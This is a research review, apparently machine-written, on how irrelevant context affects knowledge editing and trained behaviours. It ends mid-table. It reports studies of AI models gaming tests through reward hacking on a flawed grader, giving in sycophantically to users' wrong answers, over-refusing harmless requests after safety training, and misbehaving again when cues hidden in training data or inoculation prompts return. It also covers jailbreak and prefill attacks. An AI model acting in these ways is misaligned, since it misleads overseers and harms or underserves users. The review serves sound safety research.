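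ROME's original results contain another test of unrelated text. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) points out that CounterFact's paraphrases deliberately place unrelated text before the reworded prompt. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one on 100% of the direct prompts and 96.4% of the paraphrases, but the average gap between the two probabilities shrank from 97.9 points to 62.7. Measured against the unedited model, the paraphrases retained 92% of the edit's effect on how often the new answer was more probable and 66% of its effect on the gap. Rewording the prompt caused some of this loss, but nobody has separated its share from that of the unrelated text.

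All these prefixes are short. Longer padding could do more harm, since the key sometimes lost most of its similarity when Yan and colleagues used 512-token passages.

### CoRE's penalty on variation between prefixes

Park and colleagues' editing method, CoRE, changes MEMIT's search for the new value in two ways. MEMIT uses bland openings that begin with words such as "The" or "Therefore". CoRE uses 15 sentences that name the subject, the old answer or the new answer, so the search has to find a value that works in more difficult contexts. It also adds a penalty to the loss:

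penalty = λ / (m · D) × the sum, over layers ℓ and pairs of prefixes i < j, of ‖h(i, ℓ) − h(j, ℓ)‖²

Here h(i, ℓ) is the hidden state at layer ℓ when prefix i comes first, m is the number of layers included, D is the length of each vector and λ sets the penalty's strength. For 15 prefixes, the sum over pairs equals 15 times the total squared distance from the average state, so the penalty directly reduces variance. Park and colleagues added it because ordinary MEMIT edits made the hidden states vary more across prefixes.

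| Llama 3 8B | Unedited | MEMIT | MEMIT with CoRE's prefixes | Full CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, clean prompt | 1.3% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 92.4% |
| Success, sentence linked to the old answer | 0.9% | 72.7% | 80.1% | 83.1% |
| Success, sentence naming the old answer | 0.4% | 46.4% | 49.8% | 55.4% |
| Other facts left unchanged | 48.1% | 34.7% | 35.3% | 34.8% |
| General ability | 49.9 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 47.6 |

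For linked sentences, the new prefixes supplied most of the gain on Llama, which supports the coverage view. On Mistral, the penalty contributed more. CoRE harms other facts no more than MEMIT does, but it doesn't repair the damage MEMIT causes. A stronger penalty also tended to lower success on clean prompts. On the older GPT-J, CoRE scored 76.7% with linked sentences, about the same as PMET's 76.6%.

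During editing, CoRE uses sentences that name the old answer, but edit success is still 37 points lower after such sentences than on clean prompts.

Attention explains less of CoRE's advantage than Park and colleagues suggest. They counted how often the linked word received more attention from the last token than any other part of the prefix. If attention were random, this would happen 21% of the time. In the unedited Llama model, random words received the most attention 41% of the time and words linked to the old answer 62%, so distinctive words attract attention. For words linked to the old answer, the figure fell to 59% after MEMIT and 58% after CoRE. That one-point difference does not easily explain a ten-point difference in success, though an average over all heads could hide a larger change in a few important ones.

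### Text that argues against the edit

Some preceding text disputes the new fact. In *SAKE*, Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) tested edits with two kinds of prompt, one that raises doubts about the new answer and one that suggests the old answer is correct. Unlike padding, these prompts contain a claim about the question.

SAKE edits a model's activations without changing its weights. For each fact, it collects the final-layer activations on about 100 paraphrases, with and without instructions that elicit the new answer. It then fits a linear map, m(h) = Ah + b, that gives the activations without instructions the same mean and covariance as those with instructions. When a new prompt falls within a set distance of the paraphrases, SAKE applies the map before the model chooses its next word.

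| Share of replies with the new answer, 150 edits | Doubt about the new answer | Support for the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 33.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, new fact stated in the prompt | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, SAKE | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 1.3% | 23.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, new fact stated in the prompt | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, SAKE | 92.0% | 98.7% |

On clean prompts, ROME succeeded more than 99% of the time with both models. The doubting prompt is repetitive, and Scialanga and colleagues note that it often makes models repeat their input. That may be why ROME did worse on Llama 2 when the prompt only expressed doubt than when it openly supported the old answer. The 1.3% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model returned to the old fact.

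Resistance to contrary text isn't always desirable. If the edited fact later changes, a user may have good reason to correct the model, and SAKE would probably override the correction. Its distance check may also fail when a long, irrelevant document precedes the prompt, because the added text could move the prompt too far from the paraphrases for the map to apply. The doubt tests don't cover that case.

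### Facts that need their original context

Editing can also fail in the opposite way, when the model recalls a fact only if the right text comes first. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on whole passages containing several facts, then asked about each fact separately. Facts from later in a passage were harder to recall, and one measure of overlap with the correct answer fell by up to 56%. When the researchers put the preceding text back, without the answer in it, the probability of the correct answer almost fully recovered.

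They also prove that this can happen in a simplified transformer. If a relevant token and an incidental one together receive nearly all the attention during training, one gradient step links the new answer to the combination. Without the incidental token, the model returns to its old answer.

Splitting the passages into separate sentences helped later facts slightly but hurt early ones, perhaps because words such as "he" no longer had a clear referent. COIN instead trains the model to make similar predictions from the full passage and from only its last few tokens, which reduced the dependence on context by 45.2%. This is strong evidence for the coverage view, because the clean prompt was the unfamiliar one here.

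### Local weights, wider effects

ROME's designers used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They ran the model on a factual prompt, ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, and restored internal states one at a time to see which brought back the correct answer. On average, edits worked best in the middle layers that causal tracing identified, which seemed to confirm that those layers stored the facts.

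Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing results predict where ROME edits succeed, using 652 facts in GPT-J. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. This is partly because ROME succeeded over 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left to explain. But they reached the same conclusion using the paraphrases, which include unrelated text. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override information from others. Tracing shows where information passes through the model, which may not be the best place to change it.

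In later work on editing, Park and colleagues cite this result as their reason for choosing MEMIT's layers by trial. They settled on layer 3 alone for Llama.

Edits confined to a few matrices can still affect how a model uses text about other subjects. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) applied 1,000 MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5 7B, then asked about facts that none of the edits had targeted. Each question came with a passage, and Anand measured how strongly the model preferred the passage's answer to the one it remembered. With false passages, the spread of these preferences across facts fell to 62% of its original size, so the model distinguished less between cases. Random weight changes of matched size left the spread at 98%. When a search system supplied correct, outdated and misleading documents together, the edits lowered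 accuracy from 59.2% to 45.4%, but they lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge exam by only about two points.

No single layer caused the effect. MEMIT changed five matrices. Applying only one of those changes barely changed the spread, while removing any one from the full set undid only about half the damage. Anand also found that after 1,000 edits, three of the five combinations of model and editor dropped to chance-level scores on the exam, even though every edited fact still passed the standard test.

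## Why some trained behaviours spread to new contexts and others do not

The model recalled some fine-tuned facts only when it was given the passage that had preceded them in training. Other trained behaviours appear in conversations very unlike the training data, as in emergent misalignment. The coverage view is consistent with both outcomes but does not yet predict which behaviours will spread.

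OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread beyond the system prompt it was trained with. ChatGPT had an optional personality called Nerdy, which had its own system prompt. A reward meant to encourage that personality also gave higher scores to metaphors about goblins and other creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest. Training applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions rose by almost the same proportion in responses without that prompt. Some of the later spread has a simpler explanation, since OpenAI reused model outputs as training data and found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5.

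### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Zhao and colleagues propose that a chat model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that answers when there is no system prompt, and that this persona still influences the model when a system prompt asks for a different character. If the training prompt evokes a persona close to the default, fine-tuning changes what the two personas share, and the behaviour spreads. If it evokes a distant persona, the change is mostly limited to that prompt.

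They tested this on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly about maths problems, confirming a user's wrong answer, and writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones (a form of reward hacking). They trained each behaviour separately under 15 system prompts in two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, producing 120 fine-tuned models. The system prompts described characters such as a merchant, an angel and a generic assistant, except for one that was a string of meaningless tokens in several scripts.

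To measure how closely a behaviour stayed tied to its training prompt, they defined narrowness as

Δ = B(training prompt) − the average of B over the other prompts

where B is the fine-tuned model's score for the behaviour under a given system prompt. The average leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour. In one experiment, Qwen learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant". It did so in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under others, so Δ was 16.6 points. In another, with three different training prompts, the averages were 63.8% and 0.4%, so almost none of the behaviour spread.

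Unlike the retained effect, narrowness doesn't subtract the untuned model's score under each prompt. So if a system prompt makes the untuned model more likely to agree with users, that increase counts as spread.

Zhao and colleagues measured the distance between personas before any fine-tuning. They ran each system prompt with 10,000 web texts, averaged the hidden states at the last input token to get a vector μ, and compared it with the vector for the default prompt:

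d = the average over a band of middle layers of 1 − cos(μ(training prompt), μ(default prompt))

The further a training prompt was from the default, the narrower the behaviour tended to be. The correlation averaged 0.72 across the four behaviours for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The paper's abstract uses the word "similarity", but the experiments measured distance. The strength of the correlation varied between behaviours, and Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance to rank training prompts, not to calculate how far a behaviour will spread.

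The correlation may not require a shared persona. If the default prompt lies near the middle of all the prompts tested, a prompt's distance from it is also a rough measure of that prompt's average distance from the others. The result would then be another case of behaviour spreading to nearby prompts, as Li and colleagues found for emergent misalignment. They argue against explaining emergent misalignment as a switch to an evil persona. After fine-tuning, misalignment depended on distance from the training data, but it did not when they used a system prompt to make untuned models act evil. They also rewrote requests for advice in the training data as coding tasks, or the reverse, while keeping the content. This reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%, so the form of the training prompts matters as well as the behaviour they teach.

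### Tokens behind narrow and broad behaviours

Zhao and colleagues then looked for the tokens that supported each behaviour. While a fine-tuned model processed a prompt, they replaced its residual-stream vectors at one layer with the untuned model's. They replaced the vectors either for the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn, or for the assistant header, which consists of the template tokens just before the answer. If the behaviour became less common, the replaced vectors had contributed to it.

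Narrow behaviours depended more on the system-prompt positions, and broad ones more on the assistant header. For example, replacing the header's vectors at layer 16 lowered reward hacking from 72% to 46% in a model trained under the generic assistant prompt. This fits the Piggyback Hypothesis that behaviours spread through template tokens that appear in every conversation.

The result suggests that a behaviour's breadth and its resistance to padding are separate properties. A document in the user's turn can change the vectors of the assistant header but not those of the system prompt. A behaviour that survives any change of system prompt may therefore be more vulnerable to a long document than a narrow behaviour whose training prompt is still present, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

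### Making a behaviour spread further

Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance from the default persona, because a correlation cannot show that this distance controls how far a behaviour spreads. They trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under a prompt describing a playful mentor as it would under the default. Then they trained the target behaviours under the mentor prompt. For comparison, they repeated the process with other pairs of prompts.

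| Training before the target behaviour | Distance of mentor prompt from default | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, confirming wrong answers | Narrowness, reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor matched to an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Two unrelated personas matched to each other | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

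Matching the mentor prompt to the default made all three behaviours spread more. Two other training prompts gave the same result, which is better evidence for the model than the correlation alone.

Distance from the default does not fully explain narrowness. In the last row, matching two unrelated personas barely changed the mentor prompt's distance, yet narrowness for confirming wrong answers fell by 9.1 points, almost half of the 20.4-point fall in the main experiment. Some of the fall in the main experiment must therefore come from the extra training itself. Conversely, the goblin behaviour stayed mostly confined to its training context even after the distance had nearly vanished.

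Earlier training can have the same effect by accident. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it to confirm wrong answers. The goblin training reduced the narrowness of the second behaviour from 20.7 to 7.4 points. They also trained a model to mention goblins in two rounds, first with no system prompt and then under a persona. The second round raised the share of replies mentioning goblins under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%, whereas on its own it would have produced a share of only 0.4%. How far an intervention spreads therefore depends partly on the model's earlier training.

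### Keeping a behaviour in one context

Zhao and colleagues also tried to confine behaviours, with a method they call persona-preserving regularization. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L = L(task) + the average over requests x of KL(f₀(default prompt, x) ‖ f(default prompt, x))

Here f₀ and f are the next-token probabilities of the original model and the model being trained. The task loss trains the model to show the behaviour under the training prompt, and the KL term penalises any change under the default prompt.

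| Model, behaviour and training prompt | Ordinary training: same prompt / other prompts | With the penalty: same prompt / other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, goblins, generic assistant | 56.0% / 39.4% | 61.0% / 4.5% |
| Qwen, reward hacking, generic assistant | 69.0% / 69.5% | 74.2% / 10.7% |
| Llama, misaligned answers, a fixed session number | 57.1% / 48.8% | 68.8% / 3.3% |

The penalty applied only to the default prompt, but it also kept the behaviours from appearing under prompts that neither part of the loss covered.

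The last row is the most relevant to padding. The system prompt gave a session number, which has nothing to do with the financial advice in the training data or the general questions in the test. With ordinary training, the number had little effect, and the model misbehaved with or without it. When the penalty held the model's default behaviour fixed, the number's presence determined whether the model misbehaved. Irrelevant text can therefore control a trained behaviour if the training data or loss encourages the model to distinguish prompts that contain it.

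The same kind of penalty had a different effect in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen on coding problems with a flawed grader, which accepted any solution that supplied its own test function if that function ran without an error. They tested the model under four system prompts, including the training prompt and one that forbade cheating.

| Training | Reward hacking | Accuracy |
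|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37–43% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 42–55% | 43–45% |
| With a penalty on any change under the training prompt | 0% | 39–42% |
| With a penalty on changes under the default prompt | at most 0.2% | 43–45% |

The penalty on the default persona nearly eliminated cheating even under the training prompt, so it prevented the behaviour instead of confining it to that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest this happened because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries. If the penalty makes the exploit rare, the model has few chances to learn it, whereas supervised training demonstrates the behaviour in every example. The experiment covered one small model and one exploit.

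### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Dubiński and colleagues tested three ways of reducing emergent misalignment: mixing harmful training data with ordinary data, training on ordinary data afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that they seem to request the harmful replies. All three appeared to work on standard questions, but some misalignment returned when the test prompts contained cues from the training data. The researchers call this conditional misalignment.

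A set of recipes made the first method easy to check. The fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o trained on them gave no misaligned answers to standard questions and scored as well as the original model on a truthfulness test. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

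| Method | Standard questions | Questions with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes mixed with safe recipes, GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% on three sea-themed questions |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations, GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% with a coding system prompt |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching, GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% with a teaching prompt |

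The rates differ greatly, and the second is so low that the later training must have removed nearly all of the problem. The third effect was also much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%. But the misbehaviour that returned was broad. Once the cue was present, a model whose harmful training examples were all poisonous recipes or insecure code could give harmful advice or endorse extreme views on other subjects.

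Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning produces both a general shift in behaviour and a shift tied to features of the training prompts. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled its coding tasks. The mitigations they tested mainly reduced the general shift, which is the one that standard tests measure.

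A developer who tests a model only on clean prompts and finds no misbehaviour can't conclude that training removed it, because it may return in another context. Similarly, a wanted behaviour that appears in the test may disappear in a different context. Testing in more formats helps, but someone who doesn't know what harmful examples the training data contained is unlikely to guess which cue triggers the misbehaviour.

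*ContextLift* (2026) treats the cue as spuriously correlated with harmful answers. If a context appears only with harmful answers, the model learns to respond to the context, and generic safety data does not correct this. The paper proposes copying contexts from the harmful prompts into prompts with good answers. This covers only cues that appear in the harmful prompts, and the study tested one small model. Still, the spurious correlation explains why the choice of ordinary data matters as much as the amount.

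### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, which is part of the third method in Dubiński and colleagues' study, uses context deliberately. The developer trains the model with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the prompt before using the model. In a toy example from *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), every training reply was in Spanish and capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the prompt was removed.

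The usual explanation is that the prompt makes the unwanted replies less surprising. If the untuned model would already write Spanish when told to, Spanish replies add little to the loss, so training changes the model's default behaviour less. In line with this, Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that prompts that elicited a behaviour more strongly before training were also better at preventing the model from learning it. Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier work in which the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a realistic reinforcement-learning setting.

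However, the inoculation prompt can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 90 examples that matched details of Hitler's biography, along with about 3,000 ordinary ones. Without inoculation, the models identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name in the format of the 90 examples. With inoculation, nine of ten models rarely or never did so when tested without a system prompt. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate in those nine to nearly 100%. Prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back, as did some that shared only a few words with the original. Results varied a lot between training runs. When models were trained with a second inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought the persona back.

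Restoring the inoculation prompt caused less misalignment when training was more realistic, with replies that the model wrote itself or that included reasoning. GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. With the prompt restored, it gave misaligned answers on other subjects 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training replies, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training replies included reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning explains the wrong answers in much the same way as an inoculation prompt does.

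### Predicting which prompts bring a behaviour back

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) compared similarity of wording with similarity of the model's hidden states, because prompts with opposite meanings can trigger the same behaviour. They inoculated two Qwen2.5 models against harmful advice and, separately, against writing in capitals. For each test prompt, they measured how close the hidden state just before the answer was to the average hidden state for the training examples.

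| Behaviour and model | Rank correlation with hidden-state similarity | Rank correlation with text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The hidden states predicted which prompts would bring the behaviour back, and for capitals, text similarity did not help. This gives the coverage view the kind of measure it needs, but the evidence is correlational. The researchers also predicted the raw rate of misbehaviour without subtracting the untuned model's rate, and some of their prompts openly asked for bad advice, which even an untuned model may give. *An Emergent Mirage* raises further doubts about internal measures, as it found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature.

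### The confound in inoculation results

Removing the inoculation prompt before a test removes the request for the bad behaviour, but it also makes the model's input differ from its training data. Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that researchers have credited inoculation with some of the effect of this second change. Riché and Warncke call this effect conditionalization, meaning that the model learns to show a behaviour only when some fixed pattern is present, whatever the pattern means.

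To separate the two, the researchers trained models with fixed prompts unrelated to the behaviour, such as a fact about Venus. In five of seven set-ups, these irrelevant prompts also weakened at least one trained behaviour in tests without them. In a sixth, the prompts made the behaviours generalise better, and the seventh was inconclusive. In several set-ups, just replacing one neutral system prompt with another between training and testing reduced emergent misalignment.

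They also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of paraphrases, so that no exact wording was repeated throughout the training data. This usually restored lost behaviours that the developer wanted to keep. The unwanted behaviour often returned too, which suggests that the fixed wording had helped suppress it. However, the paraphrases may also have made inoculation itself less effective.

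Riché and Warncke ran each condition only once, on fairly small models, and could not determine how much of the effect comes from conditionalization. They still think genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method succeeds. They mainly recommend that anyone who tests an inoculation prompt also train a control model with an irrelevant prompt of the same kind.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, included such a control and got a different result. They fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on risky advice, with a system prompt saying it was in an invented "quarantine" mode. The label alone did not reduce misalignment. But when they first trained the model on documents explaining that AI systems misbehave only in this mode, misalignment on unrelated tests fell from 41% to 17%. So an irrelevant label doesn't always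 confine a behaviour, and its meaning can matter. Even then, prompts similar to the training prompts raised misalignment without the label, and the benefit did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model.

In *Don’t Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues argue that unwanted behaviour spreads to other prompts when every training example has the same inoculation prompt, because nothing in the data shows how the model should behave under other prompts. They kept that prompt on examples with the unwanted behaviour and put varied prompts on safe ones, including unrelated statements and instructions not to show the behaviour. Safe examples made up 5% of the original data, and the researchers repeated these examples until they filled a quarter of the training set. Across five set-ups, the unwanted behaviour then appeared under other prompts about as rarely as in models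 trained only on safe data. Varied prompts on the safe examples helped more than a single neutral prompt, and the benefit extended to kinds of prompt that the model had not seen in training.

### From system prompts to padding

These experiments varied system prompts and short cues. None tested whether a trained behaviour persists when the context includes a chapter of a novel or thousands of tokens of filler. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their model applies to contexts set by a document or a long conversation.

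Some experiments show that missing coverage can weaken a behaviour on its own. When a behaviour disappears because a researcher removes an irrelevant sentence, the prompt has become shorter, so neither dilution nor the general harm of long inputs can be the cause. Changing a session number hardly affects the length of the prompt or the attention available to the rest of it, so these causes are unlikely there too. These results support the coverage view's mechanism, but they don't show that it explains losses in long prompts, where dilution and general degradation may also contribute.

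Another difference could make padding less harmful than these cues. The session number and the fact about Venus were fixed during training, so the model could learn to depend on them. A document that a user pastes in was not part of that pattern, so it can weaken the behaviour only by moving the model's internal state away from the states that training covered. How far it does so probably depends on the document. Researchers could test this by applying Kwon and colleagues' measure to padded prompts and comparing the results with those from an untuned model.

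Long documents mention many things, so they are more likely than short filler to contain a cue for the trained behaviour. A report on the shipping industry is irrelevant to a question about tax, but it may still cue misbehaviour in the model trained on poisonous fish recipes. A developer who tests that model with random tokens or unrelated fiction could find no problem at any length, and still miss misbehaviour that a few sentences about the sea would bring back.

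## Training for the same answer with and without irrelevant text

If a few sentences about the sea can bring back a trained behaviour, a developer could use consistency training to make the model answer as though those sentences were absent. The developer takes a prompt that the model handles well, adds text that should make no difference, and trains the model to give the same response as it did without that text. Nobody has to write the correct answers, because the training uses the model's own responses to the original prompts.

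### Matching the model's own answers

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to two failures. A sycophantic model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user. A jailbreak is wording that leads a model to do what it would refuse if asked directly. In both cases, the model responds well to the clean prompt but badly when someone adds extra text, called a wrapper, around it.

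The output version of the method, which comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues, has three steps:

1. The model answers the clean prompt x, and the researchers save its answer y.
2. They add a wrapper, such as a remark that the user prefers a wrong option, to make an altered prompt x′.
3. They fine-tune the model to write y in response to x′.

The loss is the usual fine-tuning loss, the average of −log p(y | x′; θ) over the pairs. The main difference is that the same model generates y just before training. Training on saved answers from an older model can teach outdated rules or make the model less capable. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy on answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's score on a general-knowledge exam fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. It scored 89.1% when trained on its own answers.

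### Matching its activations

The activation version trains the model's internal activations before it answers. Irpan and colleagues first tested whether this could work by replacing Gemma 2 2B's residual-stream vectors on a wrapped prompt with those from the clean prompt, at every layer and prompt position. With this patching, the model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without it. Patching a single layer raised the rate to only 65%.

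A deployed model has no clean prompt to copy from, so training has to teach it to produce similar vectors itself. The loss is

L(activation) = the average over layers ℓ and shared positions t of ‖h(x′, ℓ, t) − h₀(x, ℓ, t)‖²

where h is a residual-stream vector in the model being trained and h₀ is the matching vector in the original model, which stays fixed. The answer does not appear in this loss.

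The shared positions are the longest run of tokens that both prompts end with. This run always has at least one token, because every prompt ends with the same closing token. It excludes the wrapper, whose tokens have no true counterpart in the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues tried training on all positions, but the model's behaviour diverged.

If the padding is a novel placed before the request, the shared ending includes the whole request, but if the novel comes after the request, the shared ending is only the closing template tokens. Later text cannot change the request's own vectors, so they need no correction, but the training signal then comes from very few tokens. Irpan and colleagues note the same weakness for jailbreaks that add text at the end, although the method still reduced those jailbreaks.

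### Results and over-refusal

For the jailbreak experiments, the researchers kept only requests that the model refused when they were clean and answered when they were wrapped. This left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model. The table gives results for the two largest models of the newest generation tested.

| Model and test | Original | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
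| Gemma 3 27B, avoids sycophancy | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, avoids sycophancy | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, jailbreaks that succeed | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbreaks that succeed | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, answers harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks | 97.1% | 89.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

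The two versions did about equally well on sycophancy, but output training was far better against jailbreaks. Output training also made Gemini refuse more than a quarter of the harmless requests in the last row. That test has only 105 requests, all chosen because they look harmful, so refusals would be less common in ordinary use. Irpan and colleagues left out the harmless examples that developers normally mix in to prevent over-refusal, and they expect adding them would help.

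The output and activation losses change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, training on the output loss moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, while training on the activation loss barely reduced the output loss.

### Training on the model's current replies

Output training uses a fixed set of answers, and a model may lower its loss by memorising what the wrappers look like. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, proposed training on replies that the model writes as it learns. They keep a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. The model in training, the student, answers the altered prompt. The teacher sees the clean prompt and scores each token of the student's answer:

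δ(t) = log p(student; y(t) | altered prompt, answer so far) − log p(teacher; y(t) | clean prompt, answer so far)

The average of δ over the student's own answers is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, which training reduces. If a jailbreak leads the student to start complying, the teacher assigns the compliant words a low probability, so those words get the largest penalty.

Across three models, the share of answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 11.2% after training on fixed answers and to 8.1% after on-policy training. Both methods stopped nearly all jailbreaks of the kind used in training. Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each defended model. On two Qwen models trained with fixed answers, the attacker succeeded with about 12% and 4% of new harmful requests, compared with 0% and 1% after on-policy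 training. The size of on-policy training's average advantage is unclear, because the fixed-answer method stopped 87% of these attacks according to the abstract but about 95% judging by the results section.

On-policy training also did less damage to general ability. Jailbreak training with fixed answers reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy to single digits on three general tests, while on-policy training preserved much more of that accuracy. None of those tests covered long contexts. On-policy training also takes more compute, since the student generates new answers at every step.

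### Which target suits which failure

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two internal targets. One matches the values inside each MLP, using cosine distance. The other matches each head's attention weights, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. Both methods compare only tokens that the clean and altered prompts share, and train small LoRA corrections to the attention matrices.

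They tested the four targets on several failures. The second row of the table gives the rise in compliance when someone writes the first words of the model's reply to push it into complying. In the third row, a user rejects every answer for 20 turns, after which Gemma often writes as if in distress. In the last row, the prompt contains 32 innocuous biographical facts about a harmful figure, and the model may start to answer as that person.

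| Failure | No training | Output | Residual stream | MLP | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards a user's wrong answer (no training = 1) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reply begun by an attacker, Gemma 3 27B | 36% | 0% | 80% | – | 36% |
| Distress at turn 20, everyday requests | 62% | 0% | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Takes on a harmful persona | 93% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 49% |

The internal targets worked best on sycophancy, where the same question appears in both prompts and a short wrapper changes how the model processes it. They failed when an attacker wrote the start of the reply, because the prompt's vectors are the same with or without the attack, so the loss has almost nothing to correct. MLP matching succeeded only when combined with output matching. In the rejection test, most of the long conversation has no counterpart in the clean prompt. Output training avoids both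 problems by specifying the reply directly.

The jailbreak results were less consistent. Attention matching cut the attack success rate on one test from 49% to 24% in Gemma 3 27B but raised it from 6% to 27% in Qwen3-4B. Output matching had little effect on average, unlike in Irpan and colleagues' experiments. The smaller LoRA updates may explain the difference.

Gautam and colleagues also applied output matching to models whose inoculation prompt had become a trigger. With that prompt restored, the models gave misaligned answers 29% to 40% of the time. Training each model on fewer than 200 of its own clean answers, with the trigger added to the prompt, removed at least 96% of the misalignment. Most paraphrases of the trigger also lost their effect. This method requires the developer to know the trigger, which is a serious limit when any passage in a long document might be the cue.

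### From wrappers to padding

None of these safety experiments tested long unrelated documents, random tokens or foreign-script filler. The closest cases are the 20-turn conversations, the biographical facts and some of Irpan and colleagues' jailbreaks, which hid a harmful request in a long list of harmless ones. In all of them, the added text makes a particular wrong response more likely. Padding doesn't favour any particular response, so training that reduces the influence of such text might not reduce the effect of length.

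Researchers have trained models to match answers under real padding, but to improve ordinary ability. Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SoLoPO*, took 5,000 questions with about 1,100 tokens of relevant documents and mixed in random unrelated documents until each context had about 7,500 tokens. Their loss has two parts:

L = L(preferences, short context) + α · |r(short, y) − r(long, y)|

The first part trains the model to prefer good answers when it is given only the relevant documents. The second part is a penalty that grows if padding changes r, a score based on the probability the model assigns to a good answer y. The table shows Qwen2.5 7B's scores on question answering at two context lengths.

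| Training | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 34.6 |
| Preferences, short contexts | 69.1 | 46.6 |
| Preferences, long contexts | 64.9 | 45.6 |
| Short contexts plus the matching term | 70.8 | 57.3 |

The benefit held in contexts more than four times as long as those used in training, and the average score on short tasks hardly changed. The test's long contexts were built in the same way as the training data, but the model also improved on real documents. *LongPO* (2025) uses a related constraint that keeps a model's behaviour on a long input close to the original model's behaviour when given only the essential information.

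### Safety training on long contexts

Another approach is to train safe behaviour on long inputs directly. *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training set of 17,000 examples that average 40,900 tokens. It also tested whether safety training on short prompts would carry over to long ones. The scores in this table are the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which the model picked the safe response. Every row after the first also includes general long-context training.

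| Safety data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 51.4 |
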